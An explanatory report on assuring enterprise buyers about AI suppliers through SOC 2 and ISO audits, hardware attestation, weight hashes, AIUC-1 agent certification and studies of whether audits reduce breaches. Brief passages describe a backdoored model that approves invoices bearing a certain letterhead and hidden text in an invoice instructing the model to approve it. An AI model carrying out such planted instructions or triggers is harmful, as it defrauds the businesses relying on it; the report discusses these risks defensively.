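# Assuring AI model suppliers to enterprise buyers without disclosing weights or training data

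## What does an enterprise buyer need to know about a model it cannot inspect?

A company that uses an AI model in its business seldom receives a copy of it. Instead, it pays for access to the supplier's computers, which receive text or images from the company's software over the internet and return an answer. The buyer bears part of the loss if the model fails or the data leaks, but it cannot examine the model or the machines that run it. Assurance is evidence that gives such a buyer grounds to believe what a supplier tells it. Some of this evidence is routine. Accountants and certification bodies have long examined how software companies protect customer data, and AI suppliers now show buyers the same kinds of report. Researchers are also developing newer, largely experimental methods that use supervised access, special chips or cryptography to test the model itself while keeping its contents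 secret.

### What the supplier keeps secret, and why

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run or copy it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why suppliers guard them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. Those prices are dated, but they show why theft is attractive, since a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

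Theft also removes the supplier's control over how the model is used. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and refuse requests, but it can't do so with a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can also reveal methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns them can save a great deal of computing.

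Training data is the text, images and records from which the model learned. Much of it comes from public websites or commercial data sellers, so suppliers have less control over it than over the weights, but they still treat their selection as valuable. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California disclosure law, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). Suppliers also have a legal motive for secrecy, because listing their sources makes copyright cases easier to bring. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

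### What the buyer sees instead

The buyer gets a connection to the model, some documentation, the supplier's published test scores and usually a security report. How much more it can learn varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

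Companies that sell mainly to businesses did better, and IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which many buyers would consider first, belong to a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the job.

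Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so, according to a commentary by Julius Hattingh for the Institute for Law & AI. A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI argued its appeal on November 18, 2026. The court had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The law requires only high-level summaries and does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. A buyer can therefore learn roughly where the data came from, but little about whether it included a particular file.

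### Five claims a buyer may want assured

A bank that also sells home insurance might buy access to a model that reads each insurance claim, including its photographs, invoices and letters, and marks it for quick payment, review by a human adjuster or fraud investigation. The bank may want assurance on five separate statements by the supplier.

1. The supplier protects the buyer's data. The bank's files contain addresses, account numbers and sometimes medical letters. The bank wants to know that an intruder cannot copy them and that the supplier's staff cannot browse them.
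2. The supplier protects the weights from theft and tampering. An intruder who altered the weights might make the model approve every invoice with a certain repair firm's letterhead, while it handled all other files normally.
3. The model performs and behaves as the supplier states. The supplier might advertise that the model catches nine forged invoices in ten and makes no more mistakes with customers from poor districts than with others.
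4. The model that answers the buyer is the one that somebody tested. The bank may run a trial in March and sign a contract. In June the supplier may switch the bank's requests to a cheaper model that misses more forgeries.
5. The training data has the origin and properties that the supplier states. The supplier might say that it trained the model only on licensed insurance files, and that it kept the files in its published fraud test out of the training set.

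Evidence that supports one conclusion about a supplier or its model may not support another. For example, a supplier can protect its data and weights well but sell a model that sorts insurance claims badly. That protection depends on how the supplier runs its company, including who holds passwords, how fast engineers fix flaws, and whether anyone checks security alerts.

The bank can check some of this alone. It has thousands of settled files, so it can run a sample through the model and compare the results with its adjusters' decisions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), which proposes cryptographic proof of test results, describes repeating a supplier's tests as costly or impossible for users. That is too pessimistic for a bank with its own labelled files. But a trial measures only what the bank thought to test, on the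 day of the test. It doesn't show who can read the bank's files on the supplier's machines, and it shows little about training data.

It also leaves the supplier free to change the model afterwards. South and colleagues point out that a high-performing model may cost more to run, so a supplier can gain by serving a different model from the one it advertised. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reported that a group of AI researchers told the appeals court in the xAI case that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and test questions.

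### Why the supplier's own word is weak evidence

The supplier knows how careful it has been, but the buyer does not. Economists call this hidden quality. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard account of the damage it can do, and uses second-hand cars as its example. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer who pays p can therefore expect a value of only 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. This is less than the price whatever p is, so no car sells. When the market collapses only partially, adverse selection drives out the good cars first.

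Businesses are adopting AI models fast, so the market has not collapsed. This is partly because of remedies Akerlof himself named, including guarantees and brand names. A few well-known suppliers sell to the same customers year after year, and a customer who finds the quality poor can leave. But this works only if the customer can detect the problem. The bank will notice if the model sends obvious forgeries for quick payment, but it may never notice that an intruder copied its files or that the supplier used a cheaper model in June. A guarantee has the same weakness, since the buyer must show that the supplier broke it.

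So a milder form of the problem remains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how responsible developers pay for safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims and spend less. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful supplier more.

A careful supplier needs a signal that a careless one will not copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such a signal is informative. In its example, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and those in the other are worth 2. A level of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers choose no education if 1 > 2 − y\*, and the more productive ones choose y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. Education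 then separates the two groups perfectly, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example.

Education sorts the two groups only because it is harder for one than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A claim on a supplier's website doesn't separate good suppliers from bad ones, because any supplier can write it. Liability for false statements helps deter lying, but mainly when somebody can later prove the lie.

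A security certificate helps a buyer tell careful suppliers from careless ones if a careless supplier would have to spend much more to obtain it. It doesn't help if the examiner asks few questions and charges everyone the same fee. Such a certificate can even mislead buyers. In *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found that websites with the best-known trust seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

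### What an independent examiner adds

Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent auditor examine a supplier's confidential material under controlled terms and publish a conclusion others can rely on. The supplier has full access to its own systems but also a stake in the conclusion, and an independent outsider who tests only the public product cannot see what lies behind it. The auditor can learn what a supplier's own announcement may leave out, such as the exact conditions of a test, or whether the supplier softened or withheld bad results. One audit can also serve many buyers, which matters to a bank with no AI specialists of its own.

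Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States identified safety problems before release, and the developers then fixed them, so outside testing can improve a model. This does not show whether an auditor's favourable opinion predicts fewer failures later. On that question, Brundage and colleagues offer arguments and parallels with other industries more than measurements. Several of them also have an interest in the answer because they work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. They acknowledge that the company under audit usually pays the auditor, and that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because suppliers change their systems constantly.

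### Two meanings of "attestation"

Accountants and computer engineers both use the word "attestation", for quite different things.

An auditor's attestation is a signed opinion by an independent examiner that a supplier's statement about its controls is fair. Controls are the rules and mechanisms a company uses to prevent or catch problems, such as cancelling an employee's password on the day the employee leaves. The best-known attestation in the software business is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security and sometimes other matters. Buyers use ISO 27001 certificates in a similar way, which certification bodies issue against an international standard for managing security.

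A hardware attestation is a message, signed with a key held inside a chip, that identifies the software running on that chip. The buyer's computer checks the signature and compares the software's identity with the expected one, without relying on human judgment. Secure enclaves, which are isolated and encrypted parts of a computer that even the machine's operator is not meant to read, depend on these messages.

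A supplier that calls its service "attested" tells the bank very little unless it says whether the evidence comes from an accountant or a chip. An accountant can find out whether the supplier really cancels old passwords, which a chip cannot do, but works from samples and records that are mostly from the past. A chip can show which program is handling the bank's files at this moment. The bank has to trust the accountant's competence and independence in the first case, and the chip manufacturer's design and safekeeping of keys in the second.

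### How a hash commits a supplier to one model

Hardware attestations and cryptographic proofs both need to identify an exact model without revealing it. They can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns a file of any size, including terabytes of weights, into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from the hash or to construct a second file with the same hash.

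A supplier can publish a hash of its weights, H(W), which commits it to those weights without revealing them. Suppose it publishes H(W) in March, and an evaluator reports that the model with that hash caught nine in ten forged invoices. If the supplier retrains the model in May, or shrinks it to save money, the new weights have a new hash and the March result no longer covers them. South and colleagues build on this by having the supplier publish, for each test input x, the model's answer f(x), the hash H(W) and a proof that weights with this hash produced the answer. Together these form an evaluation attestation, a record anyone can check that a model with a given hash obtained a given result on a given test. When a buyer later sends its own input, the supplier can attach the same kind of proof to the answer, and the buyer can compare its hash with the one in the attestation.

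The hash alone does not show that the weights are any good, or that they are the ones answering the bank. A supplier could post hashes for ten models and later mention only the one that did best, so the report has to name the hash, and the test should take place after the supplier posts it. H(W) also covers only the weights, so the supplier can rewrite the standing instructions it places before every request, or change the filters on the answers, without changing the hash.

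The bank also cannot compute H(W) itself, because it does not have the weights. It needs an auditor with access to the weights file, a chip that measures what the computer loads, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything about its secret inputs.

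## What does a security attestation check, and how is one produced?

A bank that asks an AI supplier for evidence of its security is more likely to receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both than a hash or a cryptographic proof.

Before 2011, accountants often examined technology companies under SAS 70, a standard designed for a different purpose, and the companies then advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified" (Schoenfeld, 2024, *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants, responded by creating the SOC family of reports. Within that family, SOC 2 deals with security.

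The new report isn't a certification either, as an AICPA vice president explained on the Journal of Accountancy's podcast. It has no pass mark, and the buyer gets an accountant's opinion and a long document showing what the accountant examined.

### From scope to opinion

The supplier first chooses what the accountant will examine. It names a system, such as the service through which business customers reach its model, and picks from five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The categories contain 61 criteria, 33 of them under security, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe. The supplier also chooses and pays the accountant.

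Each criterion states an aim, and the supplier chooses how to meet it. For example, one supplier might keep former employees out of its systems by cancelling their accounts by hand, and another might do so by linking the accounts to its payroll software. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are matters an auditor may consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the supplier's controls need not address all of them. Two suppliers with SOC 2 reports can therefore have quite different controls.

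Next, the supplier writes a description of the system, including what it has promised customers and which controls it uses to keep those promises. Its managers sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are adequate. Both go into the finished report. The sample in AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) also contains the auditor's opinion and a list of tests with their results. The supplier therefore writes much of the report itself.

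The auditor then tests the controls. Suppose the supplier states that it cancels every employee's password on the day the employee leaves. The auditor can ask the manager in charge, watch the procedure, inspect records or repeat the check independently. In a typical test, the auditor would draw a sample of perhaps 25 names from the list of everyone who left during the period and compare each person's leaving date with the date their account closed.

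A sample can miss a weakness. If the supplier had left one account in twenty open, a random sample of 25 would miss all of the open accounts with probability 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. The sample also can't include anything missing from the list it was drawn from. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the example of software that confirms encryption on every database it monitors, but someone still has to check whether it monitors all the databases that matter.

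KPMG also advises buyers to look at how the auditor tested each control. An auditor who relied mainly on asking staff has little evidence that the control worked. Testing a single instance is also a weak method. For example, one security alert shows that the supplier's monitoring tool produces alerts, but not that staff dealt with them throughout the year. KPMG sells these examinations and competes with cheaper firms, so it has an interest in making buyers choosy. But an attestation report lists the auditor's tests, so a buyer can check this advice against any report it receives.

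If two of the 25 accounts had stayed open for a week, the auditor would record an exception, and the supplier could add an explanation. The auditor then judges whether the controls still meet the criteria. They might if, for example, another control would have stopped a former employee from logging in. If the controls do meet the criteria, the opinion is unqualified, or "clean", despite the exception. A qualified opinion means the supplier meets the criteria except in a stated respect. An adverse opinion means the failures are serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. A buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions. KPMG suggests a thoughtful report with some findings can be more informative than a clean one.

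### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A supplier could write a good password procedure, obtain a Type 1 opinion on it, and then ignore it. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, so it requires records of people following them.

The period covered by a Type 2 report varies in length. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024), on an AI-based product, covers the twelve months to September 2024. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a travel company, covers only December 2024 to February 2025, so it gives a customer no evidence about the other nine months of the year. Suppliers often fill the time since the last report with a "bridge letter", their own unaudited statement that nothing important has changed.

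### Controls that belong to somebody else

A clean opinion usually assumes that the company's customers and its subcontractors operate certain controls of their own. The managers of ANS, a British cloud-services company, made both assumptions when they asserted that its controls met its commitments from August 2023 to July 2024 (ANS, 2024).

Accountants call the customer's share "complementary user entity controls". The bank might have to keep its access keys secret, remove its former employees from the service and decide which staff may upload medical letters. If a bank employee publishes an access key by mistake and a stranger uses it to read claims files, the supplier's report can still be accurate.

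Subcontractors matter more for AI because so many suppliers rent their computers. A supplier can include a subcontractor's controls in the examination or carve them out. ANS (2025) carved out Microsoft Azure, which hosts its cloud services. ANS's description lists the types of control it assumes Microsoft has, but it does not disclose Microsoft's actual controls, and ANS's auditor did not test them. A customer who wants evidence about those controls also needs Microsoft's report.

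The bank could depend on a longer chain of suppliers. A small software company might sell it the claims service, send each file to a large developer's model, and store the results with a cloud provider. If the small company's SOC 2 report carves out the other two, it covers only that company's own work, and the bank needs a report from each of the three to cover the handling of a single invoice.

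### Who buys these audits, and at what price

No regulator collects SOC reports, so Schoenfeld gathered data on them by hand. About 29% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had SOC audits. Companies that manage data for corporate customers were more likely to have them. The share was about 62% among the index's information technology companies and 65% in a random sample of 50 much smaller technology companies.

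These audits are expensive for large companies. After allowing for industry and other differences, Schoenfeld found that they were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, a 70% increase. At an assumed $300 an hour, that would pay for 3,000 hours of work. Alphabet paid $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018. The report on Amazon Web Services covered 92 controls, including ones over encrypted transfers and software development.

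Schoenfeld treats the fee as a lower bound on the audit's value, assuming that managers buy an audit only when it is worth the price. But an audit could be worth the price either because it makes the company more secure or because large customers refuse to sign without one. The study can't distinguish between these reasons because it measures adoption and cost, not breaches.

A high price alone does not make the report a good signal in Spence's sense either, because the report would have to cost a careless supplier more than a careful one. With SOC 2, the extra cost would come from repairing controls or explaining exceptions, and its size depends on how thoroughly the auditor checks. Schoenfeld's figure also comes from very large companies, and KPMG notes that software for collecting evidence can lower the cost for small ones.

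### ISO 27001 and the more prescriptive schemes

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, the procedures a company uses to identify its security risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them, and correct what goes wrong. An auditor from a certification body reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its procedures. An annex to the standard lists 93 possible controls, and the company may leave some out if it justifies the decision in writing. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

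The buyer usually receives a page or two that names the company, the scope and the dates, but omits the auditor's tests and the problems they uncovered. The buyer therefore learns less about individual controls than it would from a full SOC 2 Type 2 report, but gets some evidence that the company keeps looking for weaknesses, including ones that no current control addresses.

Buyers in many countries recognise the certificate. In *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation*, Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2026) analysed its spread across 128 countries between 2006 and 2017 and concluded that organisations may use it as a signal to customers, especially where regulation is less strict. That helps explain why companies seek the certificate, but it does not establish that the holders are more secure.

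Three other schemes prescribe more of the controls. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard for protecting card data, includes specific duties such as regular scans for weaknesses. HITRUST, an American organisation with roots in health care, offers several levels of certification, from a basic set of controls to a much larger set tailored to the company's risks. Cyber Essentials, which the UK government backs, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and defence against malicious software.

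| Scheme | Who examines | What they test | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Controls that the supplier designed, against the AICPA's criteria | A long report with the opinion, tests and exceptions, usually in confidence |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | The management system and a sample of the chosen controls | A short certificate that states the scope |
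| PCI DSS | A qualified assessor, though many smaller companies assess themselves | Prescribed protections for card data | A summary declaration of compliance |
| HITRUST | An approved outside assessor, whose work HITRUST then reviews | Prescribed controls, with a score for each | A certification letter and, if the supplier shares it, the scored report |
| Cyber Essentials | A certification body, which checks the company's own answers; at the "Plus" level it also tests devices | Five basic technical protections | A certificate valid for one year |

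A prescriptive scheme makes companies easier to compare, because every company with the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, for example, has answered the same questions. But such a scheme can miss risks specific to one company. None of the five protections in Cyber Essentials was designed specifically to prevent the theft of model weights.

### How far this evidence answers the bank's questions

These schemes help the bank most with the safety of its own data. A Type 2 report on the right service, with confidentiality and privacy in scope, contains direct evidence about who can read customers' files, how the supplier grants that access and whether it deletes files when it promised to. PCI DSS helps only if the claims files contain card numbers.

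The same controls give partial evidence of how well the weights are protected, because keeping intruders out of the computers that serve customers also protects the copy of the weights stored there. But researchers may keep other copies on training machines outside the scope of the report. The auditor also judges the controls against the supplier's commitments to its customers, which need not mention the weights.

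None of the schemes measures how well a model does its job. This includes processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category that concerns whether a system processes information completely, accurately and on time. An auditor could use it to check that every uploaded invoice reaches the model and that each answer returns to the right customer, but this would not reveal how many forged invoices the model accepts. *AI Accuracy*, a page from the accounting firm Sensiba, states that SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or bias.

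To fill the gap, Sensiba sells a different service called agreed-upon procedures. The accountant runs specified tests on the model and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. This could give the bank real evidence about forged invoices, provided that someone other than the supplier helped choose the tests.

The schemes also provide little protection against a supplier changing its model without telling the buyer. Under SOC 2's change management criterion, the auditor checks that the supplier authorises, tests and approves changes to its system. A supplier that moved the bank to a cheaper model in June could easily satisfy this criterion as long as its engineers had tested the new model and the right manager had approved it, even if the change was bad for the bank.

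An auditor examining the live service has no particular reason to check where the training data came from, because the supplier collected it before the service existed, often on different machines and with different staff.

### New criteria for AI

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of SOC 2 with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring and training data management, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The draft also covers data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from, and prompt manipulation. An attacker could manipulate a prompt, for example, by hiding text in an invoice that tells the model to approve it.

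The draft cuts the number of criteria from 61 to 50, and 17 of them contain AI wording, according to a count Fitzgerald cites. It expands change management from one criterion to three and includes a point of focus on evaluating AI models that a supplier obtains from others. This point of focus would matter to the bank if it bought from a small company that uses a large developer's model.

But the AI material consists of points of focus, which remain optional, and the AICPA is still developing guidance on how to apply the criteria to AI. The AICPA will take comments until January 15, 2027. The new criteria would apply to examinations that begin on or after December 31, 2027, although suppliers could adopt them early. A report covering the twelve months from that date would not reach a buyer until 2029.

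ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI. It specifies a management system for the risks of developing or using AI, and a certification body audits that system in much the same way. Its controls include recording where training data came from and assessing how an AI system might affect people. A certificate is therefore some evidence that the supplier has a procedure for such records. The buyer does not receive the records, and the standard sets no minimum test scores for models.

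AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, comes closer to testing the product. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as sending emails or updating a database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the scheme. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps. It then attacks the working system to see whether it invents facts, leaks data, obeys hidden instructions, produces harmful content or uses its tools unsafely. Bodies such as the British certifier BSI then audit the supplier's policies and procedures, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains.

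These tests cover how a model behaves, which an ordinary SOC 2 examination does not. The bank would learn from them whether a doctored invoice can hijack the claims agent, but not how often the agent misjudges an ordinary forgery. The same company, AIUC, wrote the standard, approves the auditors and tests systems that it has helped to improve. The supplier decides which agent to submit.

The AICPA and AIUC nevertheless announced a joint certification on October 19, 2026. They described it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains. It is less than two months old and has no track record.

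### What OpenAI and Anthropic show their customers

OpenAI lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of its business products and its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The examination covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, which ContractPod's report also omits. OpenAI also holds ISO 27001 certification, the related ISO 27701 certification for privacy, and ISO 42001 certification for its AI management system.

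OpenAI's compliance credentials differ in scope. Its PCI DSS compliance applies only to the parts of ChatGPT that support payments on a user's behalf. Its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR register is at Level 1, which is a self-assessment. A bank can check in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) whether SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 cover a particular enterprise product. The 2025 SOC 2 report covered only January to June of that year, and OpenAI has since given customers access to a 2026 report.

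For its commercial products, Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and a configuration suitable for American health records. Customers can request copies of the documents. Anthropic says Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued the ISO 42001 certificate. An accreditation board oversees Schellman, so a buyer who doubts the certificate can at least find out who supervises its issuer.

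OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists are so similar that they give the bank almost no basis for choosing between them, though they may help it rule out a supplier that has had no independent examination. To find any difference in how carefully the two companies protect customers' files, the bank would have to compare the systems in scope, the auditors' tests and the exceptions in the confidential reports.

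## Did audited and certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

The bank may find from the confidential reports that one supplier's auditor tested more controls and recorded fewer exceptions. This is a reason to expect fewer breaches at that supplier only if companies with good reports have suffered fewer than similar companies without them. No published study appears to have tested this for SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The nearest evidence comes from financial audits and American hospitals, and it suggests that outside scrutiny helps a little, in some organisations and against some kinds of breach. Certification bodies and their supporters publish more impressive figures, but without a fair comparison.

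### What a good test would need

A researcher would need a dated list of the companies that obtained a report or certificate, a complete record of breaches, and a group of similar companies that obtained neither.

The researcher could then compare how the two groups changed. Suppose 5% of the certified companies had a breach in the year before they obtained the certificate and 3% in the year after, while the rate in the other group fell from 5% to 4%. The certified group's rate fell by two percentage points and the other group's by one, so the estimated effect of certification is a fall of one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had obtained a certificate. That assumption fails if, for example, companies tend to seek certificates in the year they hire a better head of security.

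A bank choosing between suppliers only needs evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches, because a certificate that only careful companies obtain predicts fewer breaches even if it prevents none. If the bank asks its current supplier to become certified in the hope of being safer, it needs evidence that certification itself reduces breaches.

Even a list of certified companies is hard to compile. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and no regulator collects them. For ISO 27001, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen searched the websites of 97 large Finnish technology companies in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026). They found 35 with certificates, only 18 of which had put the certificate itself online. They had to assume that every certified company would mention its certification on its website. A certificate may also cover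 only a single data centre, so a researcher would have to find out whether each breach happened inside the certified part of the company.

Breach records probably omit most breaches, and the dates they give may be wrong. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found that share sales by company insiders jumped in the ten days before companies said they had discovered a breach. This suggests that some managers knew earlier than they admitted.

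Under-reporting would do limited harm if it affected audited and unaudited companies equally, because the ratio between their breach rates would stay the same. But an audit may make a company better at noticing breaches. Suppose 4% of unaudited companies are breached each year and a quarter of those breaches become public, while 3% of audited companies are breached and half of those become public. The public record would show rates of 1% and 1.5%, so audited companies would look 50% more likely to be breached even though they are safer. Under-reporting could also make certified companies look safer than they are, if they hide more breaches because they have more to lose from admitting them.

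Companies choose whether to be audited, and those that do differ from the rest. This selection could bias a simple comparison of their breach rates in either direction. Schoenfeld found that companies managing corporate customers' data were more likely to buy SOC audits. Such companies also attract thieves, which could make the audits look useless or even harmful. If managers who care about security are also keener on audits, the audits could look better than they are.

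Comparing large certified companies with small uncertified ones would mostly measure the effect of size. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, found that about 1.2% of US listed companies had a known breach in an average year. After allowing for industry and several other differences, a company with 2.7 times the assets of another was about 1.1 percentage points more likely to have one.

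Because known breaches are rare, the study would also have to be large. Suppose certification cut the yearly rate from 1.2% to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who compared two equal groups would need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.012 × 0.988 + 0.008 × 0.992] / (0.012 − 0.008)² ≈ 9,700

companies in each group, observed for one year. Schoenfeld's figure of 29% of the S&P 500 gives about 145 companies with SOC audits, which would take 67 years to supply that many observations. A study of SOC 2 would therefore have to include thousands of smaller companies, whose breaches are less likely to reach the newspapers.

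### What researchers have measured for SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*, pointed out that SOC audits do not guarantee against breaches and that the audit firm typically isn't liable if one occurs, but did not measure breaches. Most research on ISO 27001 has examined why companies adopt the standard or how certification affects their share price.

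The share-price results conflict. According to the review by Özmen and colleagues, Tejay and Shoraka found no significant reaction to certificates at 32 American companies, and Hsu and colleagues found no benefit at 25 companies in Europe and the United States. Deane and colleagues studied 111 announcements and found that share prices rose. Even a consistent rise would show only what investors expected, which might be fewer breaches or new customers who insist on the certificate.

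One survey, reported in Mirtsch (2023), *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, asked German organisations whether an incident had ever affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information. Of the 53 organisations that had adopted ISO 27001, 16 (30%) reported an incident, compared with 28 of the 127 others (22%). Counting only those that answered yes or no, the rates were 47% and 28%. The article states that adopters had fewer breaches, but these figures do not support that.

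These figures don't show that the standard causes breaches either. Nearly half of the adopters had more than 1,000 employees, a larger share than in the whole sample, and large organisations have more to attack. Adopters may also be better at noticing incidents. The survey did not ask whether the incident came before or after adoption, and about a fifth of the adopters declined to answer. It reached people through trade associations and certification bodies, so its sample was not representative.

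Only 20 of the 53 adopters held a certificate; the rest followed the standard without paying for an outside audit. Özmen and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that certified organisations had fewer breaches, but the original figures suggest the opposite. A buyer who read only their review would have no reason to suspect this.

Mirtsch also compared certified organisations with those that followed the standard without a certificate, which bears on what the outside audit adds. On a scale from 1 to 5, certified organisations rated the reduction in their breach risk at 3.8 and uncertified ones rated it at 4.1, a difference too small to mean much in such a small sample. But certified organisations gave clearly higher ratings to the gains in reputation (3.4 against 2.5) and sales (2.8 against 1.8). The respondents, many of them quality managers judging their own work, apparently thought that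 the security benefit came from following the standard and the commercial benefit from the certificate.

The certification body PECB made a bolder claim in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. PECB has an interest in selling certificates, and its argument is weak even if the title is true. By PECB's own count, fewer than 24,000 companies worldwide were certified at the end of 2014. If one large company in ten was certified and certification made no difference, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that a list of ten breached companies included no certified ones. A list of the largest breaches also omits small ones, which matter just as much to the customers whose files were stolen.

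### Stricter financial audits

Liu mainly studied whether better financial audits prevent breaches. US listed companies must have an accounting firm audit their accounts, and the auditors also test controls over the computer systems used to produce those accounts, such as who can log in and who can change data. Many companies keep customer files on the same systems, so fixing a weakness in these controls may also protect the customer files.

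After adjustment for size and other differences, companies audited by the four largest accounting firms were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points less likely than others to have a breach in a given year. But companies that can afford one of these firms can probably also afford good security staff, which may explain the difference.

To get around this, Liu used the fact that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, first inspected different accounting firms in different years. The inspectors check, among other things, how well auditors test their clients' computer controls. Liu compared companies whose auditor had already had its first inspection with companies whose auditor was still waiting. The companies did not choose the inspection date, and PCAOB staff told Liu that they do not explicitly consider breaches when selecting auditors to inspect, so the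 timing should have little to do with the clients' security.

The data covered 55,827 company-years up to 2016, and the breaches came from a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. After an auditor's first inspection, its clients were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a difference this large up to one time in ten.

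A more serious problem, which Liu discloses in a footnote, is that breaches began to fall one period before the inspection. Liu suggests that some companies had already seen the risk and were strengthening their controls. But breaches at these companies may also have been falling for some other reason, in which case the inspections explain less of the fall. The estimate also comes mainly from small accounting firms, because the breach records start in 2005, too late for the study to make full use of the new inspection regime.

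Liu's second test examined what happened to an auditor's other clients after one client suffered a breach. The auditor might learn from the case and warn them, or test their controls more carefully. Liu looked only at clients in other states, because neighbouring companies might have learned of the breach from the local news. The yearly probability of a breach at these out-of-state clients fell by 0.7 percentage points (significant at the 1% level), but the effect took at least two years to appear.

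This result is stronger but fragile. When Liu controlled for year-to-year changes within each state, the estimated fall more than doubled, to 1.8 points, but was no longer precise enough to be statistically significant. The same happened with a still stricter comparison within each state and industry.

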